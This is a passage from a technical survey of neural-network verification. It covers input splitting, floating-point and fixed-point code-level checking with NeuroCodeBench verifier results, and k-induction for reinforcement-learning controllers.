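As in the annual competition, the counterexample can show whether a reported violation is real. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) checks that the counterexample lies in the input region the property covers and that the network's output for it violates the property. If either check fails, the tool that reported the violation is at fault.

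The printed counterexample is [1600, 3, 0, 1100, 720]. It can be compared with the limits of P4 line by line:

| Input | Value | Range in P4 | Within range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (feet) | 1,600 | 1,500 to 1,800 | Yes |
| Angle to the intruder (radians) | 3 | −0.06 to 0.06 | No |
| Intruder's relative heading (radians) | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Own speed (feet per second) | 1,100 | at least 1,000 | Yes |
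| Intruder's speed (feet per second) | 720 | 700 to 800 | Yes |

P4 covers an intruder straight ahead, but an angle of 3 radians, about 172 degrees, puts this one almost directly behind. It is flying in the same direction 380 feet per second slower, so it is falling further behind, and "clear of conflict" is the right advisory. Running the network on this input may well confirm that it gives that advisory, but the input doesn't violate P4.

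Other published results support the two older tools. *Reluplex* proved P4 on all 42 networks it tested, including 2_2. *NNV* (2020), which introduced the verifier NNV, reports the results of several verifiers on every network. For 2_2, Marabou, ReluVal and NNV's exact method all found that P4 holds. Any of these tools could be wrong. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, and its developers acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. Elsaleh and Katz list Marabou and NNV among four verifiers suspected of errors in the 2021 competition. But the tools work in quite different ways, so they are unlikely to all miss the same violation.

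These verdicts all predate FANNet+. Newer ones can be found in the result files of the annual competition, which runs P1 to P4 on all 45 networks, according to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023).

The printed counterexample is therefore invalid. The error could be a misprint or a confusion of units, since 3 degrees is about 0.052 radians, which is just inside the permitted range. Running network 2_2 once on the input with that angle would show whether the corrected version violates P4, though given the proofs, it almost certainly doesn't.

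### Covering the whole domain

The bins for P1 divide the domain into 3 × 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 192 boxes. A verifier could prove P1 by leaving all five inputs free within each box and showing that no box contains a violation. This would take fewer checks than the 352 segments require, but each check would be much harder, and nuXmv already timed out on line segments.

Exhaustive splitting makes the checks easier by using bounds instead of an exact search, and it divides the domain only where it has to:

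1. Compute bounds on the network's outputs for the whole box of inputs.
2. If the bounds satisfy the property, mark the box as safe.
3. Otherwise, run the network on a point in the box, such as its centre. If the property fails there, report a violation.
4. If it doesn't, cut the box in two along one input and return to step 1 with each half.

Input splitting, also called bisection or branch and bound on the inputs, divides the domain into boxes and checks each one. The domain is safe if every box is safe. The method is sound as long as the bounds are valid, because the boxes leave no gaps.

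In the example network, suppose both noises range from 0 to 0.3. The class never changes in this range, because the margin 1 + a − 3b is at least 0.1. The simplest way to compute bounds is interval arithmetic, which finds the lowest and highest value of each neuron separately. The first output, 2(1 + a − b), is at least 1.4, and the second, 1 + a + b, is at most 1.6. These bounds only show that the margin is at least 1.4 − 1.6 = −0.2, which isn't enough to prove that the class never changes.

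The bound is too low because it uses two different values of a. It assumes that a = 0 in the first output and a = 0.3 in the second. Cutting the range of a makes this error smaller:

| Range of a | Bound on the margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | −0.2 | Split |
| 0.15 to 0.3 | 0.1 | Safe |
| 0 to 0.15 | −0.05 | Split |
| 0.075 to 0.15 | 0.1 | Safe |
| 0 to 0.075 | 0.025 | Safe |

Three boxes cover the whole square, and the bound is positive in each, so the class never changes for any noise in the square.

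### Which input to split

Splitting b instead would not have worked. Both outputs are at their worst when b is large, so the bound already uses the same value of b in each. The box that contains b = 0.3 keeps the bound of −0.2 however many times the verifier halves the range of b, so the procedure never ends.

The best input to split isn't known in advance, so a verifier needs a rule for choosing one. The simplest rule splits the input with the widest range. Another common rule multiplies the width of each range by the steepest slope of the output along that input, then splits the input with the largest product, because a wide range matters little if the output hardly depends on that input. In the example, the margin changes by 1 for each unit of a and by 3 for each unit of b, so this rule wrongly starts with b. As the range of b shrinks, however, the rule switches to a, and it finishes with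 six boxes instead of three. A rule like this can waste some splits without preventing a proof.

Symbolic bounds, which track how each neuron depends on the inputs, can make splitting unnecessary. For the example network, they give the exact margin, 1 + a − 3b, and prove the property without any splits. When a ReLU can switch between active and inactive, no single linear formula is exact, so the verifier has to enclose the ReLU between two straight lines. Splitting then helps by narrowing the gap between the lines or by making the ReLU stable.

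ReluVal combines symbolic bounds with bisection. *NNV* reports that ReluVal reached the right verdict on P4 in under 3 seconds for every network, including 1.85 seconds for network 2_2. For P3, its times ranged from 0.01 to 139 seconds. FANNet+ timed out after two hours on 40 networks for P3, and its searches could not have produced a proof even if they had finished.

Splitting doesn't always save time. For P3, Marabou's divide-and-conquer mode, which splits the inputs, cut the time on network 2_5 from 58 to 13 seconds but increased it on network 1_1 from about 1 hour to more than 20 hours. Splitting increases the total work when each part is nearly as hard to verify as the whole.

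### Cuts that are not parallel to an axis

Bisection cuts a box along one input at a time. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, show where this runs into trouble, with a network of two ReLUs that computes the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1:

f(x, y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x) = max(x, y).

The output never exceeds 1, but bisection cannot prove this. The second ReLU switches along the diagonal y = x. Any box the diagonal crosses contains points on both sides, so the verifier must enclose the ReLU between two lines, which makes the upper bound slightly too high. In a square of side d at the corner (1, 1), the bound is 1 + d/2. Halving the square brings the bound closer to 1, but it remains above 1 after any number of splits.

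The problem is worst when the property has no slack. If the limit were 1.01 instead of 1, the bound at the corner would be low enough after six halvings of each input. But real networks have hundreds of ReLUs that switch along slanted boundaries, and bisection has to approximate each boundary with a staircase of small boxes.

Hjort and Rezine cut along the boundary instead. In the example, one part contains the points with y ≥ x, where the ReLU is active and f = y, and the other contains the points with y ≤ x, where it is inactive and f = x. This one cut is enough to prove that the output never exceeds 1.

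For larger networks, Hjort and Rezine's tool DCut picks a ReLU that can be active or inactive and uses its symbolic bounds to choose the cut. These bounds are linear formulas in the inputs, but the lower and upper formulas usually differ for neurons in deeper layers. One cut can therefore produce three parts, one where the neuron is always active, one where it is always inactive and one where it could be either. DCut rotates the coordinates so that the cut lies along an axis, and uses a linear programming solver to find the new input ranges. It keeps the bounds from earlier steps, since a neuron that is stable in a region stays stable in every part of it. The method is sound, but Hjort and Rezine don't guarantee that it always finishes.

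DCut's approach is close to splitting on neurons, because each cut aims to fix the state of a chosen ReLU. However, it turns that choice into a region of the input space and recomputes the bounds there, while other tools add the choice as a constraint on the whole network.

Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal on the ACAS Xu properties. DCut analysed fewer parts in 94% of the cases. It needed 17,532 safe parts to prove P1 on one network, while ReluVal needed 621,592. On another network, it proved P3 with 64 parts, while ReluVal needed 33,000. But DCut was faster in only 12% of the cases, because it calls the linear programming solver for every cut. The reduction in parts makes little practical difference for most of these problems, since DCut finished 91% of them in under 10 seconds, with an average of 0.69 seconds. Slanted cuts may be more useful on problems where plain bisection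 takes hours, but this experiment doesn't test that. The comparison isolates the effect of the cuts, but ReluVal dates from 2018, so the results don't show how DCut would compare with a current verifier.

Other recent tools try to make each split more effective. According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN added a method in 2025 called Clip-and-Verify, which shrinks a box by removing the part that its bounds already prove safe. Its developers report that this more than halved both the problem size and the total running time in one application, verifying networks that certify the stability of a control system. CORA splits inputs and neurons at the same time and repeatedly narrows the region that could contain unsafe inputs. PyRAT offers several rules for choosing which input to split, including one called ReCIPH.

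### The cost of more inputs

Input splitting works well on ACAS Xu because the networks have only five inputs. Halving the range of every input once produces 2ᵈ boxes for d inputs:

| Network | Inputs | Boxes after halving each input once |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 32 |
| Heart disease | 13 | 8,192 |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | about 10²³⁶ |

Halving each input once is rarely enough. Cutting each of the five ACAS Xu inputs into eight equal parts gives 8⁵ = 32,768 boxes. Such counts are worst cases, because a verifier splits only the boxes it can't yet prove safe, and it can leave inputs that barely affect the output unsplit. Splitting selectively doesn't help much with images, because the output usually depends on hundreds of pixels. Each pixel contributes a little to the looseness of the bounds, so halving the range of one leaves the bounds almost unchanged.

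Input splitting can still work for networks with many inputs if only a few of them can vary in the property being checked. For example, noise on the heart-disease network affects only four attributes, so halving each range produces 16 boxes.

Verifying wider input ranges also takes more computation. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) tested verifiers on digit classifiers and found that the number of cases ReluVal and Reluplex could settle fell quickly as the permitted change to the pixels grew. Neurify, which the paper introduced, settled many more, mainly because it puts tighter bounds on each ReLU's output. It was also about 20 times faster than ReluVal on average on ACAS Xu.

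Current tools choose how to split to suit the network and problem. PyRAT, for example, splits the inputs for smaller networks and problems, and splits on neurons for larger ReLU networks.

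## Checking the code that the network runs as

The methods described so far treat a network as a mathematical function, but a device runs it as a program that rounds the result of almost every operation. The rounding errors are tiny, yet they can make the program violate a property that holds in exact arithmetic.

### How rounding breaks a proof

Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give an example with a single activation function. SoftSign is a cheaper substitute for the sigmoid:

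SoftSign(x) = x / (1 + |x|).

In exact arithmetic, the softsign function x / (1 + |x|) never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit floating point, the usual number format for neural networks, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.000003.

This happens because floating-point numbers are unevenly spaced. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are u = 2⁻²⁰ (about one millionth) apart, and between 16 and 32 they are 2u apart. Adding 1 to a number just above 15 gives a sum in the coarser range, and half of these sums fall midway between two 32-bit numbers. The processor then rounds to the neighbour whose last binary digit is 0, which may be the higher or the lower one.

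| x | 1 + x after rounding | SoftSign after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 | 0.9375 |
| 15 + u | 16 | 0.93750006 |
| 15 + 2u | 16 + 2u | 0.9375 |
| 15 + 3u | 16 + 4u | 0.93749994 |

The exact function rises by only about 10⁻⁸ from the first row to the last. Neighbouring representable outputs are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the rounding of the denominator determines whether the computed result goes up or down.

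An error in the eighth decimal place matters only when the property has almost no slack. For example, in exact arithmetic, the toy network with the seed input (3, 2) keeps the class L₀ for all noise smaller than 1/4. The largest 32-bit number below 1/4 is 1/4 − 2⁻²⁶. Subtracting it from the first input and adding it to the second should give 2.75 + 2⁻²⁶ and 2.25 − 2⁻²⁶, but 32-bit numbers of this size are 2⁻²² apart, so the program stores 2.75 and 2.25. Both outputs are then exactly 1, so the program ties on an input for which the proof, which is correct in exact arithmetic, guarantees L₀.

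The rounding errors in this network's few operations add up to less than a millionth, so a proof in exact arithmetic also holds for the code if it leaves a larger margin than that. With noise of up to 0.24, the margin is at least 0.04. In a large network, the errors accumulate over many more operations, and they also depend on the order of the additions. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ is 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 is 1. ONNX, a common file format for exchanging networks, doesn't specify this order, so the same file can give different outputs on different machines.

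It is less clear how often this matters for ordinary networks. Manino and colleagues translated two sets of networks from the annual verification competition into C and reran the known counterexamples. For 206 of the 208 violated properties, at least one counterexample still worked. That is mildly reassuring, but counterexamples often break a property by a comfortable margin, while a proof has to hold even at the worst input, where the margin is smallest.

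### From a network to a formula

Code-level verification avoids the problem by analysing the program itself. The steps are:

1. Convert the trained network to plain C, which fixes the order of the operations. The tools onnx2c and keras2c do this automatically.
2. Declare each input nondeterministic, meaning that it may take any value of its type.
3. State assumptions that restrict the inputs to the region of interest.
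4. State the property as an assertion, or as an error function that the program must never reach.
5. Unroll every loop into a plain sequence of instructions.
6. Rename the variables so that the program assigns each one only once.
7. Combine the assignments, the assumptions and the negated property into one formula, and pass it to a solver.

The user is responsible for the first four steps, and the model checker performs the other three. A file that states the inputs, the assumptions and the property is called a harness. Here is one for the toy network:

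```c
extern float __VERIFIER_nondet_float(void);
extern void __VERIFIER_assume(int condition);
extern void reach_error(void);

float relu(float v) { return v > 0.0f ? v : 0.0f; }

int main(void) {
  float a = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();   /* noise on x0 */
  float b = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();   /* noise on x1 */
  __VERIFIER_assume(a > -0.25f && a < 0.25f);
  __VERIFIER_assume(b > -0.25f && b < 0.25f);

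  float x0 = 3.0f + a;
  float x1 = 2.0f + b;
  float h1 = relu(x0 - x1);
  float h2 = relu(x1 - x0);
  float h3 = relu(x0 + x1 - 4.0f);
  float L0 = 2.0f * h1;
  float L1 = h2 + h3;

  if (!(L0 > L1)) reach_error();
  return 0;
}
```

The function names follow the conventions of the software verification competition SV-COMP, so many tools accept the file unchanged. An assumption makes the checker ignore every run that violates it. These assumptions also exclude NaN ("not a number"), because every comparison with NaN is false.

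A correct checker should report a violation here, with noise just short of 1/4 on both inputs. If we replace 0.25 with 0.24, it should report that the error function is unreachable.

The harness has no loops, but the code for a larger layer does. A loop that adds w[i] · x[i] to r for two inputs becomes

r₁ = r₀ + w₀ · x₀, r₂ = r₁ + w₁ · x₁,

where every operation includes its rounding. The loops in a layer run a fixed number of times, so the checker can unroll them completely. (A controller that runs indefinitely has no such natural end.)

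This precision makes the network harder to check. A network that rounds is no longer linear on each piece, so the solver can't just minimise a linear function over a region. It usually has to translate each addition and multiplication into logical operations on individual bits, and a single 32-bit multiplication takes thousands of these operations.

### Fixed-point networks and ESBMC

Many small devices use fixed-point numbers, which have k bits for the sign and the whole part and l bits for the fraction. Every value is a multiple of 2⁻ˡ. For example, with k = 5 and l = 3, 3.25 is written as 00011.010.

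Sena and colleagues show what this does to their two-neuron network, max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂) + max(0, x₁ + 4x₂), whose output must be at least 2.7. At the input (0.749, 0.498), the exact output is 2.745. Truncating the inputs to six fractional bits gives 47/64 and 31/64, and the output drops to 2.6875, which violates the requirement. (The paper prints 2.6867, which is not a multiple of 1/64.) Rounding the inputs to the nearest multiple of 1/64 gives 0.75 and 0.5, and the output of 2.75 satisfies the requirement. The verdict therefore depends on the rounding rule as well as the number of bits.

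In 2021, researchers verified fixed-point neural networks with ESBMC, a bounded model checker for C. They replaced each arithmetic operation in the code with a function that returns the fixed-point result. They also had to choose a fixed-point format with a large enough range for every value in the network, because a value that is too large wraps around to a negative number.

The sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent needed separate treatment, since solvers handle exponentials badly. Sena and colleagues replaced each function with a lookup table. To keep the error below ε, the table needs at least

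1 + Lλ/ε

entries, where L is the length of the input range and λ is the function's steepest slope. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so a range from −20 to 20 and an error of 0.01 require 1 + 40 × 0.25/0.01 = 1,001 entries.

Their experiments used a range from −6 to 6. Refining the table's step from 0.1 to 0.01 changed one of 156 verdicts, from "violated" to "safe". With a step of 0.001, 66 of the 156 checks timed out, including every one that had found a violation, so they settled on 0.01. They then ran the counterexamples through the original functions in MATLAB and confirmed that all were real. They had no comparable check for the proofs. A proof about the table is exact if the device uses the same table, but otherwise it applies to a slightly different network from the one on the device.

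Before the solver ran, the static analyser Frama-C bounded every variable in the program, and these bounds were added as extra assumptions. This made proofs up to 100 times faster but didn't speed up the search for violations. Algebraic simplification of the formula, a simpler step, mattered even more, because without it none of the properties could be checked in 128 GB of memory.

The two main test networks were small. One had seven hidden neurons and classified iris flowers from four measurements. The other had hidden layers of ten and four neurons and recognised vowels in 5 × 5 pixel images. Most checks took minutes, but the times ranged over six orders of magnitude.

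### The same property at different word lengths

Sena and colleagues repeated the checks at every word length up to 32 bits. Most verdicts stayed the same, but some changed several times:

| Property | Safe at (bits) | Violated at (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Iris versicolor, region of 40% | 6, 8, 12–32 | 7, 9–11 |
| Iris setosa, region of 50% | 6, 7, 32 | 8–31 |
| Vowel U, region of side 20 | 7, 8, 10, 12–32 | 9, 11 |
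| Vowel I, region of side 10 | 7–9 | 11–32 |

(The check for vowel I timed out at 10 bits.)

Very short words can make a network look safer than it is. With 6-bit words, all the iris properties were safe, but the iris network needs all 6 bits for the sign and the whole part. Its inputs lie between 0 and 1, so with no bits left for the fraction, each input can only be 0 or 1. This leaves very few inputs on which the network could fail.

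The verdicts mostly stop changing at about 12 bits for the iris network and 14 for the vowel network. Sena and colleagues suggest that the unstable properties are close to failing, so a small difference in rounding can change the verdict. This seems right, and it means that a verdict at one word length is weak evidence about the verdict at another, particularly for properties that are close to failing, so verification should use the version that will run on the device.

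This also affects their most impressive result. For property P1 of ACAS Xu, they proved all 45 networks safe, while Marabou timed out on 13. But they used 32-bit words with 28 bits for the sign and whole part, which left only four for the fraction, so every weight was a multiple of 1/16. If the inputs were scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as their method prescribes, each of the five could take only 17 values. An ordinary computer could test all 1.4 million or so combinations in under a minute. The proof applies to an implementation too coarse to be useful, which is a different problem from the one Marabou was run on.

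Another way to check a deployed, compressed network is to compare it with the original. Kleine Büning (2022), in *Formal Verification of Industrial Software and Neural Networks*, encodes both networks in one optimisation problem and maximises the difference between their outputs. If no output ever differs by more than ε, a class proved to score more than 2ε above another in the original network also scores higher in the compressed one.

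### How well software verifiers do

Manino and Cordeiro, who both worked on the 2021 study, later helped build NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a benchmark for testing the verifiers. It contains 912 C programs, ranging from single activation functions to full networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each program has one property to check, which holds in 450 programs and fails in 462.

To spot a wrong verdict, one has to know the right one in advance. Manino and colleagues established it in several ways:

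- For functions of a single input, they tried every 32-bit number, about four billion in all.
- Some networks encode a logical formula, built so that it either has a solution or cannot have one. The property fails exactly when a solution exists.
- For networks with a known limit on their slope, the output at the centre of a region bounds the output everywhere in it.
- For the competition networks, they ran each known counterexample in C.

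The last method only confirms violations. The "safe" labels on 125 competition properties come from tools that assume exact arithmetic, so they could be wrong for the C code. This didn't affect the error counts, because no verifier's result contradicted these labels.

They tested eight verifiers in the versions and settings their developers submitted to SV-COMP in 2024. Each task had a limit of 900 seconds of processor time and 15 GB of memory.

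| Verifier | Correct | Wrongly "violated" | Wrongly "safe" | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAchecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11% of runs, a wrong verdict in 3%, and no verdict in the rest, but results varied widely between tools. CBMC, another bounded model checker for C, solved more than twice as many tasks as any other tool, but a quarter of its verdicts were wrong. More than half of the violations Pinaka reported were false.

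False alarms would probably be a bigger problem in practice than in the benchmark, where half the properties fail. CBMC raised a false alarm on 27% of the safe tasks and found 66% of the violations. At those rates, if only one property in ten were violated, only about one alarm in five would be real.

ESBMC gave the second-highest number of correct verdicts and made no errors. The paper's authors all work on ESBMC, although they ran it without changes. Its developers had already used an earlier version of the benchmark to find bugs, which may explain some of its advantage. But ESBMC also made no errors on the 305 tasks that were new in version 2.0, which suggests that the fixes weren't specific to the old tasks.

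### Where the tools stop

The success rate drops sharply between single layers and whole networks:

| Category | Tasks | Solved by CBMC | Solved by ESBMC | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 69 | 72 | 42% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 23 | 27 | 25% |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 22 | 25 | 16% |
| Networks with bounded slope | 108 | 55 | 16 | 9.8% |
| Networks encoding logical formulas | 96 | 41 | 16 | 7.6% |
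| Networks approximating a polynomial | 96 | 45 | 6 | 6.6% |
| Hopfield networks (small recurrent networks) | 80 | 36 | 0 | 5.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 296 | 80 | 0 | 3% |
| Probability density | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Even the single layers had only 2 to 10 inputs. Ten of ESBMC's 16 successes on the networks with bounded slope were on networks with layers of four neurons, which have fewer than 80 parameters. On wider networks, it found some violations but completed no proofs. Among the networks that encode formulas, it solved all those with five variables, which have 122 to 322 parameters, and four with eight variables.

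Symbolic execution appears to be a bottleneck as well as the solver. On the formula networks, ESBMC's memory use rose with network size up to about 6,000 parameters, then fell. Manino and colleagues think the larger runs timed out during symbolic execution, before the solver had done much work.

ESBMC's proofs for ACAS Xu look surprising next to these figures, because each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights. However, Sena and colleagues set no time limit and added Frama-C's bounds. They also used numbers with four fractional bits, which make the arithmetic far simpler than 32-bit floating point, so the older result is little evidence of how well ESBMC handles ordinary network code.

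### Functions without a definition

Many of the errors come from calls to functions in the C mathematical library, such as the exponential or the hyperbolic tangent, which appear in 180 of the 912 programs. The 1999 C standard leaves the accuracy of these functions to each implementation, and a harness normally doesn't include their code. A verifier must therefore either reject the program or use its own assumptions about what the functions return.

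CBMC usually lets such a function return any number, sometimes within a sensible range such as −1 to 1 for the cosine. This over-approximation is safe for proofs, but it can cause false alarms because the solver can use a value that the real function would never return. Of CBMC's 121 false alarms, 97 came from categories that use these functions.

The obvious remedy is to supply the missing code. Manino and colleagues tried two open-source libraries, MUSL and CORE-MATH. Over all 912 tasks, the results for the five verifiers that still worked with both libraries and solved the most tasks were:

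| Verifier | No library: correct / wrong | MUSL: correct / wrong | CORE-MATH: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 / 121 | 354 / 25 | 375 / 69 |
| Pinaka | 115 / 82 | 123 / 5 | 112 / 24 |
| ESBMC | 162 / 0 | 147 / 3 | 131 / 0 |
| CPAchecker | 37 / 0 | 46 / 17 | 39 / 0 |
| PeSCo | 49 / 10 | 46 / 45 | 48 / 10 |

No setting suits every tool. MUSL removed most of the false alarms from CBMC and Pinaka with little downside. ESBMC already contains parts of MUSL, and adding the code a second time only made its results worse. PeSCo produced 17 more wrong "safe" verdicts, the most dangerous kind of error. UAutomizer and DIVINE solved nothing once either library was present, even on programs that never call it.

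The library used in the proof also has to match the one on the device. A proof that uses MUSL's exponential function doesn't cover a device that uses a different implementation. The benchmark has the same limitation, since some of its labels assume that the library rounds every result correctly.

Some of CBMC's errors had causes other than missing functions. It raised 24 false alarms on the formula networks, which contain only ReLUs. When Manino and colleagues ran its counterexamples through the compiled programs, the outputs didn't violate the property.

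### From 2018 to the 2026 competition

Manino and colleagues also ran the ESBMC versions from nine successive competitions on the same tasks. These are the results for seven of them:

| Version | Correct | Wrongly "violated" | Wrongly "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 110 | 73 | 10 |
| 2021 | 211 | 81 | 34 |
| 2022 | 421 | 81 | 234 |
| 2023 | 436 | 85 | 210 |
| 2024 | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 231 | 0 | 10 |
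| 2026 | 114 | 0 | 0 |

A bug in ESBMC's k-induction, a method for extending a bounded search to runs of any length, made the 2022 and 2023 versions declare far too many programs safe. In 2022, 40% of the "safe" verdicts were wrong. The 2023 version's count of correct verdicts, the highest among the versions, is therefore misleading. The bug went unnoticed until the release of NeuroCodeBench 1.0 in 2023. The fixes for the 2024 competition removed all 295 errors, but also most of the correct verdicts.

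Sena and colleagues used a 2021 version of ESBMC. The tool processes their fixed-point code differently, so the errors on floating-point programs may not apply to it, but their proofs are still worth rerunning with a current version.

NeuroCodeBench 2.0 has been part of SV-COMP since the 2026 edition. According to Manino and colleagues, some verifiers improved after its introduction, but less than they had after version 1.0. ESBMC solved fewer tasks than in either of the previous two years and timed out on most of the rest.

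The competition's overall rankings don't help much in choosing a tool for networks. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, count 61 verifiers for C and 36,402 C tasks. The 912 network tasks would be 2.5% of that total. SV-COMP (2026) ranks CPAchecker first, ESBMC-kind second and Symbiotic third on reachability, the kind of property that NeuroCodeBench tests, but CPAchecker's 2024 version solved only 37 of the network tasks.

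### Before trusting a verdict

SV-COMP requires verifiers to support their verdicts with a witness, a file that describes the counterexample or the main steps of the proof. Other programs, called validators, then try to confirm it. This discourages guessing, but most validators are verifiers themselves and can be wrong too. UAutomizer, for example, ranked second among the reachability validators in SV-COMP (2026), and its 2024 version raised 12 false alarms on the network tasks. Manino and colleagues therefore relied on their own labels.

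A user has no such labels. To confirm a reported violation, the user can replace the harness's nondeterministic inputs with the counterexample's values and compile it with the real device's compiler settings and mathematical library. The values must be exact to the last bit, since rounding could change the input enough that it no longer triggers the violation. Of the eight verifiers, only CBMC and ESBMC give a full counterexample for each violation.

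All of CBMC's errors were false alarms, so replaying its counterexamples would have caught every error. Replaying them might also have rejected some correct verdicts, because CBMC can report a real violation with an impossible counterexample. Still, CBMC with a replay step looks like the most useful way to search for violations in these programs.

No single test settles a "safe" verdict, but several can expose a mistake:

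- **Make the property impossible.** If the harness calls the error function on every run, the checker must report a violation. If it still reports "safe", the assumptions probably exclude every input. Two lunar-lander tasks in NeuroCodeBench 1.0 had this fault, because the numbers in their bounds had lost their exponents.
- **Plant a violation.** Run the network on many random inputs, note the highest output, and ask the checker to prove that the output always stays below it. A reply of "safe" is then certainly wrong.
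- **Try a second verifier,** preferably one that doesn't share code with the first. PeSCo and CPAchecker, for example, gave almost identical error messages, so agreement between them would mean less.
- **Compare the code.** The compiler must not reorder additions, and any bounds added as assumptions must be correct, because an assumption that is too narrow hides real violations.

A short running time is another hint that a verdict may be wrong. Almost all the wrong verdicts in the benchmark arrived within the first few seconds, while the correct ones were spread over the full 15 minutes. A two-second proof for a network with thousands of parameters should therefore make a user suspicious.

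## Checking a network that controls a system over many steps

A classifier gives its answer once, but a controller runs repeatedly, and each output changes its next input. If a driving network turned the wheel slightly too little at every step, no single output would look wrong, but the car could be off the road after fifty steps. Rules for controllers therefore refer to whole runs and require the temporal operators, which were barely needed in the checks on classifiers.

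The model also has to include the environment. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) treats the network and its environment as one transition system. A state is what the network observes at one moment. The system can move from one state to another if the network's action in the first can lead to the second. The environment may respond to an action in several ways, so a state can have many successors. A safety property requires that no run reaches a bad state, and a liveness property requires that every run eventually reaches a good one.

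### A tank with a one-neuron controller

Suppose that one unit of water flows into a tank at every step, and that a network with a single ReLU decides how much to drain. If the level is x, the network drains ReLU(x − 2), so the next level is

x′ = x + 1 − ReLU(x − 2).

The level starts between 0 and 1 and must never exceed 3.

Bounded model checking copies the network once for each step. For k steps, the formula states that

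- x₀ is between 0 and 1;
- x₁ = x₀ + 1 − ReLU(x₀ − 2), x₂ = x₁ + 1 − ReLU(x₁ − 2), and so on up to xₖ;
- at least one of these levels is above 3.

After one step the level is between 1 and 2, after two steps it is between 2 and 3, and from the third step on it is exactly 3. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable for every k, but a solver that returns UNSAT for k = 10 has not proved that the formula is unsatisfiable for k = 11.

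The computation needed grows quickly with k. If the network has n ReLUs, the formula has kn of them and up to 2ᵏⁿ activation patterns. Loose bounds also get looser from copy to copy. When the tank's level is between 2 and 3, interval arithmetic puts x + 1 between 3 and 4 and the drained amount between 0 and 1, so it puts the next level between 2 and 4, although the true value is exactly 3. The bounds widen to 1 and 5 after another step, and to −1 and 6 after the one after that.

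With induction, the solver needs only one copy of the network, however long the tank runs. The proof assumes only that the current level x is at most 3. If x is at most 2, the network drains nothing and the next level is x + 1, which is at most 3. If x is above 2, the next level is x + 1 − (x − 2) = 3. No single step can therefore take the level above 3, and since it starts within that limit, it always stays there.

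### When one step of induction fails

Now suppose that the sensor is slow and the network sees the previous level, y, instead of the current one:

x′ = x + 1 − ReLU(y − 2), y′ = x.

Both values start at the same level between 0 and 1. Starting from 1, the level goes 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, 2, 2, 3, 4 and so on, so the limit of 3 no longer holds. A bounded search with k = 2 misses the violation because the level is at most 3 after two steps, but a search with k = 3 finds it.

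A limit of 4 holds, but one step of induction can't prove it. The induction step covers every state that satisfies the assumption, including states that can't be reached. One of these is x = 4, y = 0, which is within the limit but leads to a level of 5. It can never occur because the level can't rise from 0 to 4 in one step.

k-induction strengthens the assumption. It supposes that the property has held for k consecutive states and asks whether it can fail in the next one. A bounded search covers the first k states. With k = 2, the two states must follow from each other, and because at most one unit flows in per step, the previous level is at least x − 1. The network therefore drains at least ReLU(x − 3), and the next level is at most x + 1 − ReLU(x − 3), which never exceeds 4 for levels up to 4. This proves the limit for every number of steps.

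If the induction step returns SAT, the property may still be true, and the user has to raise k and try again. For some true properties no k is large enough, because unreachable states can form runs of any length that satisfy the property and then violate it.

The other remedy is an invariant, a fact that holds at the start and that no step can make false. In the slow tank, one invariant is "y is at least x − 1". Adding it to the assumption excludes the impossible state, and a single induction step then proves the limit. A good invariant can replace many copies of the network, but Amir and colleagues note that finding one is undecidable in general.

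k-induction can also prove liveness. Return to the first tank and require that the level reaches at least 2 again and again. The query asks for k consecutive states in which the level is below 2. For k = 2 there is such a run, 0 followed by 1. For k = 3 the first level would have to be below 0, which the invariant x ≥ 0 rules out. Any three consecutive states therefore include one with a level of at least 2. A proof of this kind gives more than "eventually", because k is also a deadline.

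### Learned controllers for computer networks

The best-known work of this kind is the whiRL project, which followed *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* by Kazak, Barrett and colleagues. The first version of whiRL, described in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* by Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), used bounded model checking. It could find violations, but it could prove important properties only under very strong assumptions, such as that runs end after a few steps. In whiRL 2.0, Amir and colleagues alternate between a bounded search and k-induction, raising k until the search finds a violation, k-induction proves the property, or time runs out. The verifier Marabou solves the individual queries.

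Both versions examine three controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards for its actions. Aurora sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet, Pensieve picks the resolution of the next piece of a video, and DeepRM assigns jobs to a computing cluster. Amir and colleagues chose them because their networks are fairly small and their inputs have clear meanings, unlike image pixels.

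| System | Required behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Never lower the rate in excellent conditions | Violated |
| Aurora | Eventually raise the rate in excellent conditions | Proved with k = 2, in a few seconds |
| Aurora | Eventually lower the rate in poor conditions | Proved with k = 5, in about 4.5 hours |
| Pensieve | Raise the resolution after good downloads | Violated |
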